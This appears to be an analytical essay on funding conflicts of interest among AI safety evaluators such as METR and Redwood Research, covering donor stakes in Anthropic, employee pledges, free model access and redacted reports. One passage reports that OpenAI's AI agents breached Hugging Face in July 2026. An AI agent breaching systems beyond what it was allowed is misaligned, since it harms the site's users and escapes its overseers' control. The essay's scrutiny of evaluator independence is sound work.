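In September 2026 the commentator Kevin Bass (kevinnbass on X, 2026) wrote that this stake had grown to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that Good Ventures Foundation holds the shares, which make up most of its portfolio. He concluded that evaluators such as METR cannot let Anthropic fail. The value of the stake is not enough to support that conclusion, but anyone can check the figure and, to some extent, whether the foundation holds the shares.

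The figure is about right. TBPN Digest, a technology news tracker, gives Anthropic's valuation in July 2025 as $61 billion. A funding round in May 2026 valued it at $965 billion, according to The Next Web. A $500 million stake that grew in proportion would have been worth $7.9 billion.

This slightly overstates the gain. When a company sells new shares, its valuation rises by the cash it receives, but the old shares do not become more valuable. Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February 2026 included $30 billion of new money, and its $965 billion valuation in May included $65 billion. Subtracting the new money from both valuations brings the stake down to about $6.8 billion.

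| Date | Anthropic's valuation | Stake if it grew with the valuation | Stake after allowing for new shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $61 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $7.9 billion | $6.8 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.6 trillion | $13.1 billion | $10.7 billion |

The last row uses Anthropic's value at the end of its first week on the stock exchange, as reported in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). All the estimates assume that the $500 million was the stake's value at the July 2025 valuation and that the charity has sold nothing since. They also leave out smaller share issues, including those to staff, so the right-hand column is probably still a little high.

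Bass's claim about the stake's location is harder to confirm. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page that collects the foundation's tax returns, lists total assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024. That total is close to Bass's $7.7 billion but cannot be the same money, because it dates from before the reported transfer, when the stake was worth a small fraction of its later value.

Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 itemises the foundation's shares, and Anthropic is not among them. The list includes private companies, such as Impossible Foods ($89 million) and the fusion company Helion ($27 million), so the foundation would presumably have listed Anthropic if it had owned shares directly. The foundation also had $173 million in venture capital and $847 million in private equity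 in funds it did not name, so it could have had a small indirect holding.

This evidence is consistent with a transfer in 2025 but does not show where the shares went. "A nonprofit vehicle" could mean Good Ventures Foundation or another charity. Granted AI gives a later total of $10.1 billion for the foundation's assets but no breakdown. An itemised return from after the transfer would settle the question.

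Even if the foundation holds the shares, Bass's claim that they are most of its portfolio was doubtful when he made it. If the foundation's other assets were still worth $7.9 billion, as in June 2024, then $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares would have made up 49% of the total, and $6.8 billion would have made up 46%. At the November 2026 price, they would make up 57%. These percentages are rough because the other assets have surely changed in value too.

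The 2023 return also shows where the foundation's earlier wealth came from, which Bass's account leaves out. Moskovitz gave it $1.9 billion that year, nearly all in publicly traded securities. Anthropic was private at the time, so the gift cannot have been Anthropic stock. Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook, and that money, rather than gains from Anthropic, has paid for most of Coefficient Giving's grants so far.

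But Good Ventures had a financial interest in several frontier AI companies well before the reported transfer. In June 2023 it held $281 million in Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI; $278 million in Nvidia; $226 million in the chipmaker TSMC; and $193 million in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Together these came to about a sixth of its assets. A general fall in AI shares would therefore reduce the value of much more than its Anthropic stake.

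### Tallinn's case for investing

Tallinn's money passes through fewer steps. He provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on large-scale risks, including AI. Its grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn has said that about half of his giving does not appear on the fund's list. Several evaluators estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and the fund combines their estimates, so the decisions don't depend on a single programme officer.

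People often ask Tallinn why he invests in AI if he thinks it is so dangerous. In an online discussion of Anthropic's early investors, he described his policy roughly as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found venture capital without him. His giving also grows with his wealth, and he thinks the world needs it more if AI progresses quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do well.

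The last point makes the investment a kind of insurance. A donor who expects fast AI progress to be dangerous would want more money in that situation, and AI shares provide it. Tallinn admitted that he could not easily sell shares in private companies, so the money might arrive too late if AI advanced very fast. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should reduce that problem for donors who still hold its shares.

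Tallinn also accepted that the criticism was fair if he thought of his choice as a policy that people like him might follow. A community of safety-minded investors might affect whether Anthropic gets its money, even if a single investor may not. He thought it plausible that having such investors helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he was unsure. Still, he did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined to invest.

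This argument is mostly about whether the investment made AI more dangerous, and it does little to resolve the concern about conflicts of interest. Anthropic might have raised the same sum without Tallinn, but he would then have had no stake in the company when deciding which of its critics to fund.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he did not want to signal approval of the company's plans and worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about it. Tallinn replied that the signal had made him hesitate too. Another participant added that investing can make it socially harder to criticize a company later, which could be true even for an investor who plans to give away all the profit.

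### What changes when a charity owns the shares

Donors do not profit personally from shares they have given to a charity. If Anthropic's price doubles, Moskovitz and Tuna cannot spend the profit on themselves, because US law bars a private foundation from passing its gains back to its founders. They therefore have less reason to resent a grantee whose report hurts the company. A donor who has only promised to give shares away could still change their mind, but generally cannot take the shares back once a charity owns them.

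However, a donor who transfers shares may still control the grants. Moskovitz and Tuna were two of Good Ventures Foundation's three directors in June 2024. The transfer also did not change their ties to Anthropic. They were early investors, and donors who believed in a company from the start may still want it to do well, even with nothing to gain. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with them, now works at Anthropic.

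The grant budget still depends on the share price. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's allocation from $175 million to $1 billion for the global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. It acknowledged in the announcement that much of its expected future funding "depends on the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". It did not name the assets, but it most likely meant AI shares.

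The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* took the argument further, warning that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If the shares crash, there will be less money for checking AI companies, perhaps just when the need for it grows. The point about money seems right, but whether the need would grow depends on the cause of the crash. An accident would increase it, while a general loss of interest in AI might not. Most of Coefficient Giving's past grants came from the Facebook fortune, so a crash would threaten the field's expansion before it threatened groups' existing grants.

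### A worked example

The following example, with invented but realistic numbers, suggests that dependence on a share price gives a single grantee quite a weak incentive to protect the company.

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion in assets, including $6 billion in shares of one AI company, and gives away 5% of its assets, or $500 million, in grants each year. Five percent is roughly the legal minimum for private foundations in the United States. Good Ventures Foundation's charitable spending in the year to June 2024 was 4.8% of its assets at the end of that year.

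A foundation with $10 billion, including $6 billion in an AI company's shares, would lose $1.8 billion if those shares fell by 30%. If its budget is 5% of its assets, the budget would fall from $500 million to $410 million. If the foundation cut every grant by the same percentage, a watchdog that gets 2% of the budget would receive $8.2 million instead of $10 million, and would probably have to lay people off.

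But one watchdog's report is very unlikely to cause a fall like that. Suppose instead that a critical report lowers the share price by 0.1%:

- The foundation's shares lose 0.1% of $6 billion, or $6 million.
- Its annual budget falls by 5% of that, or $300,000.
- The watchdog's grant falls by 2% of that, or $6,000 a year.

The effect on the share price would be too small to notice. Anthropic's shares fell 13% on their first day of trading, from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*).

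Losing the grant would cost the watchdog $10 million a year, more than 1,600 times what it would lose through the share price. If publishing the report raises the chance of losing the grant by just 0.06 percentage points, the expected loss is already $6,000 a year. A director who wants to protect the organisation's income therefore has almost no reason to worry about the share price, but does have a reason to worry about how the foundation's staff will react to the report.

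The connection between the share price and any one grant is even looser in practice than in the example. Foundations do not cut every grant equally, they can spend more than 5%, and wealthy donors can top them up after a bad year. Moskovitz and Tuna gave away more than $600 million in 2025, by Coacci's count, and Coefficient Giving planned to give $2 billion in 2026.

The calculation is different for a campaign that could transform the industry. If a group won a ban on training more capable models, and the ban halved the company's share price, the foundation in the example would lose $3 billion. Its annual budget would fall by $150 million and the group's grant by $3 million. A group that wants a ban presumably thinks it is worth more than the lost grant money. But the foundation has more reason to object, because it would bear the whole loss and each grantee would bear only a small part.

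If the share price affects anything, it most likely affects which groups the foundation funds. A foundation might prefer research on making powerful models safer to campaigns against building them, and its managers might believe they chose on the merits. There is no public evidence that a wish to protect the Anthropic stake has led Coefficient Giving to turn down a campaign. Such evidence would be hard to find even if this had happened, because there are many respectable reasons to reject a campaign for a ban.

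### Bak-Coleman's objection

Some critics think it is a mistake to focus on exactly who holds the shares. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) responds to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The letter urged frontier AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman looked into who funds the forum's members and where their staff used to work, and mapped the connections.

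He repeatedly found the same pattern, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He then applied METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in an assessment. To help readers judge, he asked them to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures". He doubted that putting a charity between the investors and the evaluators would remove the investors' influence.

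Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that some of the billionaires had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. He answered that the problem is structural and does not depend on what any individual did or intended. He added that the public has to be able to see evaluators as independent, regardless of how much influence donors actually have.

The oil comparison is persuasive partly because it is vague about who pays. Most readers will probably picture a charity that an oil company set up, and Bak-Coleman's link to the World Health Organization's statement on a foundation funded by Philip Morris makes that more likely. In those cases the company chooses to pay and can stop. A closer comparison would be a foundation that owns oil shares and pays for research on oil spills, with donors who cannot get their money back. Many people would still want to know about the shares, but they would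 probably trust the research more than if BP had paid for it.

A map of connections also does not show how strong each one is. A former job at a small charity and a grant that covers half of an organization's budget are very different ties under the National Academies committee's criteria, even if both appear as lines on the same map. Bak-Coleman said that his map was not exhaustive and that he had used AI extensively to help build it.

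The best reply to Bak-Coleman is therefore that the charity replaces the conflict of interest with a weaker one. The donor no longer profits from the company, and the grantee loses almost nothing when the shares fall. The grantee still has an ordinary dependence on its funder, which may have opinions about Anthropic. To show that this dependence distorts a watchdog's work, a critic would need some evidence that Coefficient Giving rewards gentle treatment of Anthropic, or at least that its grantees believe it does.

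This reply weakens Bak-Coleman's comparison with oil, but it does not restore the independence he says is missing. Coefficient Giving is so large in this field that many groups could not easily replace its grants, and outsiders have no way to check what its staff would do after a damaging report about Anthropic. An evaluator can truthfully say that its funders get no private profit from Anthropic, but it cannot expect the public to accept that as proof that it is independent of them.

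### Redwood Research and an OpenAI incident

A stake in one company can also create a conflict of interest when a watchdog investigates another company. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR to analyse the breach. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers, according to The Next Web.

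Eight months earlier, Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36,566,000 for research on keeping control of AI systems and on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Redwood's main known tie is to this funder, whose donors had invested early in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Redwood has also done joint research with Anthropic. If these ties had any effect, they would push Redwood to be too hard on OpenAI, whereas most worries about watchdog funding are that it makes watchdogs too soft.

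Anthropic's share price again gives Redwood very little motive to criticize OpenAI. A damning report on OpenAI might send some customers to Anthropic and lift its shares slightly, but Redwood's part of the gain would be trivial, as in the worked example. The more plausible concern is that people at Redwood might expect Coefficient Giving to welcome criticism of OpenAI, or might know and like more people at Anthropic.

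Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient Giving takes Anthropic's side. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", he told Smith, adding that he did not think the organization had the same personal stake as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. The couple's financial ties also extend beyond Anthropic. Coacci lists a 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit arm among their gifts, and if Good Ventures has kept its Microsoft shares, it also gains when OpenAI does well.

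OpenAI chose its own investigators, which creates the opposite incentive, because an organisation that wants companies to call on it after the next incident has a reason to be tactful. Redwood may therefore have had a small incentive to be harsh and another to be lenient, and there is no reason to think the two would cancel out.

Undue harshness toward OpenAI is probably easier to catch than undue leniency toward Anthropic. OpenAI knows its own systems and would have every reason to point out errors that made it look worse. If Redwood went too easy on Anthropic in a similar investigation, Anthropic would have no reason to complain, and hardly anyone else would have the access to notice. Once Redwood has investigated both companies on similar terms, comparing how it describes incidents of similar severity would be a useful check. A disclosure form that covered only money from OpenAI would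 miss Redwood's connection to Anthropic.

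## Gifts from AI company founders, staff and linked foundations

The people who run Anthropic own far more of it than Moskovitz and Tallinn, who invested from outside. The seven co-founders alone hold about 1.69 billion shares, as Sataua reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). Those shares were worth about $148 billion at the closing price on November 23, 2026, more than ten times the estimated value of the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away.

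Anthropic's founders and about half of its staff have promised to give some of their shares to charity. Some of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and that helped build the field of AI safety. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so AI safety watchdogs could soon have many potential donors at a company they scrutinize.

### From an employee's shares to a grant

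Technology companies usually pay their staff partly in shares that employees earn over several years. Before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, its staff had few chances to sell their shares. In February the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, an AI news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

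Anthropic also matches shares that its employees pledge to charity. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each pledged by a newer employee. A pledge of 1,000 shares at the higher rate sends 4,000 to charity, worth about $350,000 at the November 23 price. The added shares carry no vote, but they generally convert to ordinary voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. Other shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for its giving.

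The match makes it harder to separate an employee's gift from a company grant. At the higher rate, Anthropic provides three quarters of the money. A watchdog that refuses corporate grants but accepts gifts from staff could therefore receive money that comes mostly from Anthropic. The company has less influence over these gifts than over its own grants, however, because the employee picks the recipient.

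Many of these shares will probably go into donor-advised funds first. Anthropic works with providers of these funds, such as Daffy, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The funds have no minimum annual payout, so the money could stay there for years.

A lock-up, an agreement not to sell shares for a set period after a listing, also delays the gifts. Pollard reported that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The dates below come from Canelakes and from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The 10% cap comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), which described a draft of the terms.

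| Date | What holders may sell |
|---|---|
| First trading day, November 2026 | About 315 million shares held by staff, former staff and non-founder executives, up to 10% of that group's locked-up holdings |
| December 15 to February 2 | About 1.3 billion more shares, in four releases |
| After the results for 2026 come out | About 1.7 billion more |
| Mid-May 2027 at the latest | Most holders' remaining shares, and some of the founders' |
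| Mid-November 2027 at the latest | The founders' remaining shares |

Little of this stock can have reached watchdogs yet. But a nonprofit that hopes for gifts in 2027 already has a reason to stay on good terms with likely donors, much as a grantee does before its grant comes up for renewal.

### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. In a January 2026 essay, chief executive Dario Amodei described the pledge as a response to the danger that AI will concentrate wealth to a degree that "will break society". At the listing price of $83 a share, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion.

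The pledges do not bind the founders. Anthropic called them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in the registration document for its listing, Canelakes reported. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They could give through private foundations or donor-advised funds, and the gift would become final only when they did so.

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly at first, but that he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

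A founder who keeps the promise in full will still be an insider. A company that the founders own together holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Sataua found that a founder remains a member of that company by keeping 2% of the voting shares they held at the listing, so they could give away the rest and still help decide how it votes. Giving the shares away would remove most of a founder's financial interest in Anthropic's success, but they would still have built the company and may still run it.

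### How much money, and how much for AI safety

The most widely quoted forecast comes from Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 she estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. She assumed that donors would spend 10% of these assets, or $37 billion, each year. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, rounded this up to "$40-ish billion" in his interview with Smith. He compared it to four or five Gates Foundations and noted that it would still be less than 10% of American giving.

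The assumed 10% payout rate is generous. At 5%, roughly the legal minimum for private foundations, the same assets would produce about $18.5 billion a year. A donor-advised fund could pay out nothing. The forecast also depends on both companies going public, their shares holding their value, and people keeping promises they could legally break.

On paper, though, the commitments have already passed $370 billion. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that Anthropic's new charitable fund, its employees' pledges and the company's match were together worth $156 billion at $95 a share, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $220 billion in spring 2026. The pledge by Anthropic's founders would add about $128 billion at the same share price, bringing the total to around $500 billion. The total moves with the share price, and the part TechCrunch estimated had shrunk by $12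 billion within four days.

Neither Ransohoff's forecast nor Berger's includes a figure for AI safety. One percent of the $37 billion would be $370 million a year, about nine times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave out in 2024, and 5% would be almost $1.9 billion. These percentages are only illustrations, but even a small share would probably change the field.

Watchdogs may receive more than a small share of Anthropic employees' donations, since many of those employees took their jobs because they worry about AI. But effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare, and Transformer pointed out that donors who rely on advisers such as GiveWell may mostly fund malaria nets. Anthropic itself pledged $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits in November, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter, a toy programme and a charity called GLIDE. Even money for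 AI safety may not reach watchdogs, because much of the field does technical research on making models safer rather than assessing companies.

Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient Giving would become, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each make their own decisions. Coefficient Giving invites gifts from people who want to donate more than $250,000 a year. If many of Anthropic's donors give through it, its staff will choose many of the grantees. Employees would then have less direct ties to the watchdogs their money supports, but watchdogs would depend more on a funder that many of them already could not replace.

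### Anthropic's fund and OpenAI's foundation

Both companies also have large charitable funds of their own. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares, or 846.8 million, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Those shares were worth about $74 billion in late November. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a set baseline.

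These additions would make the fund's value grow faster than the share price. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price, at which the fund's shares were worth about $70 billion. If the price rose 50% to $124.50 and the board added the full 2%, the fund would own about 7% of the company, worth roughly $148 billion, more than double its value at listing.

Anthropic owns the fund outright. It chose a limited liability company over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. Whoever controls Anthropic therefore controls the fund, unless the company sets up a more independent arrangement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the company's board, while the founders have the decisive vote on most other shareholder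 matters. In October Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The company has since promised more detail in the coming months.

A watchdog that refuses company money would also have to refuse this fund's grants, because a grant from a wholly owned subsidiary is a corporate grant. Anthropic has ruled out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or political giving, so advocacy groups could not use the money for lobbying. The company itself, however, gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

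The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI. AI Coachella Valley (2026), a regional AI site, put the stake at roughly $220 billion, which fits the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Whereas Anthropic has legal control of its fund, the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint OpenAI's board since the company restructured in October 2025. But the two boards had nearly the same members at the time, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

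The OpenAI Foundation already funds groups whose work is close to a watchdog's, including the Youth AI Safety Institute, and Berger described "AI resilience" as one of its big areas. It has a stronger conflict of interest than Good Ventures has over Anthropic. Both endowments rise with an AI company's value, but the OpenAI Foundation's directors also oversee the company its grantees might criticize.

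### What is different about an employee's gift

An engineer at Anthropic may know that the company rushed a safety test but not be free to discuss it in public. Paying outsiders to scrutinize the company is one of the few things this engineer can do without resigning or leaking, and such a donor would be disappointed by a gentle report. Outside investors rarely know as much about what goes wrong inside a company. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's staff spending their money on improving their own industry, because they know it so well.

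But employees also have more to lose. When Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit, they gave up the profit on it. An employee who pledges half of $10 million in shares still owns $5 million, and would lose $1.5 million if the price fell by 30%. The company also pays the employee's salary, and a critical report may be about their friends' work. An employee can sincerely want more scrutiny of AI companies and still feel that a report about their own team is unfair.

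The employee's job matters as well. A gift from someone who designs data centers is a fairly distant tie. The tie is much closer if the donor answers the evaluator's questions or decides how much access it gets, because that person could then affect both the evaluator's income and its work.

Having many small donors should help protect an evaluator's independence if those donors react to its reports separately. If 200 employees each provide 0.5% of the evaluator's budget, losing any one of them matters little. But people at the same company talk to each other, so a report that angers one donor could anger many others.

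### What evaluators have decided

METR used to accept gifts from AI company employees other than senior decision-makers, and kept those gifts below half of its funding. In March 2026 it told Transformer that it did not take money from AI company executives or from "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that it had generally been much stricter in practice. METR's *Why donate?* states that it now refuses all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

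Other organisations have chosen differently:

| Organisation | Gifts from frontier AI company staff |
|---|---|
| METR | Refuses them |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher | Refuses them |
| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | Reportedly accepts them from non-executives |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Had no published policy in March 2026 |
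| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | Accepts money from the companies themselves |

AVERI's reported rule makes sense if the main worry is that a company's leaders could use gifts to influence an evaluator. It excludes gifts from the people with the most power over the company and allows them from others who might want it checked. But a mid-level researcher who runs a company's safety tests may have more contact with evaluators than most executives do. METR's earlier exclusion of people it worked with handled such cases better, but it required someone to make a judgment about each donor that outsiders could not easily verify. A complete ban is easier to check and explain, but it also turns away money from the employees who most want their company held to account.

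Even with the ban, some employee money could probably still reach METR. The ban's wording should cover a grant that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund, since the employee directs the gift. It is less clear whether it covers an employee's gift to a pooled fund whose managers then decide to support METR. METR lists Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds among its supporters, and Transformer expects Longview to receive money from Anthropic's employees. Because the managers choose the recipients, an individual donor could not punish METR without also withdrawing support from the fund's other grantees. But some of METR's budget could still come to depend on Anthropic's fortunes.

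In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. The new version recommends that leading companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers. If such gifts count as a financial interest, the evaluators that Anthropic's staff most admire could have to decline their donations to remain eligible.

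### Will the overseen pay the overseers?

Effective altruists were already discussing in December 2025 how a wave of donations from Anthropic's employees would affect the causes they support. Transformer quoted a commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, who predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". The commenter warned that critics could easily portray groups that took the money as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

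In an online discussion that followed the article, another critic argued that effective altruism made AI safety a priority, which led some of its members to join AI companies. Those companies made them rich, and in this account they will now give to the causes the movement recommends, including groups that oversee their employers. This requires no plan or dishonesty, because donors will prefer groups whose work seems sensible to them, and people at Anthropic may find an evaluation that feeds into the company's policy more sensible than a campaign to stop the company. The critic considers a watchdog captured once its funding would prevent it from publishing a finding that seriously threatens its donors' interests, even if no such finding has come up yet.

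The critic expected the objection that thousands of employees will not act as a bloc. Some disagree with the company's policies and might even fund campaigns against it. The critic replied that donors need to agree only enough to change which groups grow. Another participant thought hiring mattered more than anything that happens to people after they join, because Anthropic attracts people who already share its view of AI safety. If so, these employees might have funded the same groups anyway, and their salaries would explain only why they can now give so much more.

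New funding from other sources would weaken the argument. The critic mentioned government AI safety institutes and foundations with no roots in effective altruism. METR already lists The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters.

The critic also predicted what would happen over the next five years if the worry is right. Money from Anthropic shares would make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits. Groups that call for binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the field as a whole. METR would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it found substantial money from governments or other donors outside the industry.

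The prediction about METR is a poor test because METR now refuses employees' money, which alone could slow its growth. The prediction about groups that want binding limits is a better test, although donors may sincerely doubt those groups' strategies. Nobody will be able to tell whether the field has crossed the 40% threshold unless watchdogs ask where their money came from and publish the answer, because much of it may arrive through donor-advised funds and pooled funds that do not name the original donors.

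## Free model access, redaction rights and job moves

METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, but it still depends on those companies for access. They let it use their models for free, and sometimes show it models and records that hardly any other outsiders can see. People also move between evaluators, companies and funders, and some are friends or spouses. A list of grants wouldn't show any of these ties.

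### What free tokens are worth

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR free model access and tokens. METR uses them for evaluations, research and engineering, so the companies support its everyday work as well as its formal assessments of them.

METR has not said publicly what the tokens are worth. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, guessed in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that they are worth millions of dollars, but showed no calculation. Gyges argued that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that an evaluator that refuses cash but accepts tokens is not independent.

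A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests that the guess is possible. If METR tested a model on 200 tasks, ran each task six times, and used 10 million tokens per run, it would use 12 billion tokens. At an average price of $5 per million, testing one model would cost $60,000, and testing 20 models a year would cost $1.2 million. Research and engineering would add to this. The total could easily be several times higher or lower, because it depends mostly on how long the agents run.

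The list price also somewhat overstates the gift, because running a model presumably costs the company less than it charges customers, and METR would probably run fewer tests if it had to pay.

If a company stopped providing free tokens, METR could still use donors' money to buy access to the company's public models, but not to its unreleased models, internal data or interviews with its researchers. METR once wrote in an online discussion that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity or expertise. A company that wanted to punish METR could therefore do more damage by withholding that access than by charging for tokens.

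METR has acknowledged that this dependence affects its work. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that began in February 2026, a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR offered this option partly because it needs good working relationships with companies, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

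### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest published assessment of a single company shows that an evaluator can get unusual access and still have little control over what it may publish. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR published the results a week later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

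Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on an AI news site, reports that METR's estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and involved about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which included measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. This was more than METR had expected (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or get direct access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and staff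 statements.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the report. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, though Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions".

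The agreement also let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used these rights to publish a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, but that it had covered all the important ones.

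Readers therefore know roughly what kind of information is missing, but not the details. For example, METR found no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the details behind that finding. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator might have interpreted it differently, so the public has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR said that readers had to do so more than would be ideal.

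Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, Brinsa reported. This is a serious argument, particularly for people who already think AI is advancing too quickly, because a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same. But the same argument would also justify redacting a good deal of embarrassing information, and only METR and Anthropic can tell which redactions were necessary.

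Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get any report. He also suggested that the US Congress demand the full version.

### What the redactions did not stop

Anthropic let METR publish some unflattering findings. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In a private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and said the speed-up was plausibly higher. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

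METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). In a companion to the assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

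Anthropic could have removed the figures from the private report because they were not public, but it did not. METR published all this two weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing. This is some evidence that Anthropic did not use its redaction right simply to protect its image, though the evidence is imperfect because investors may like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before.

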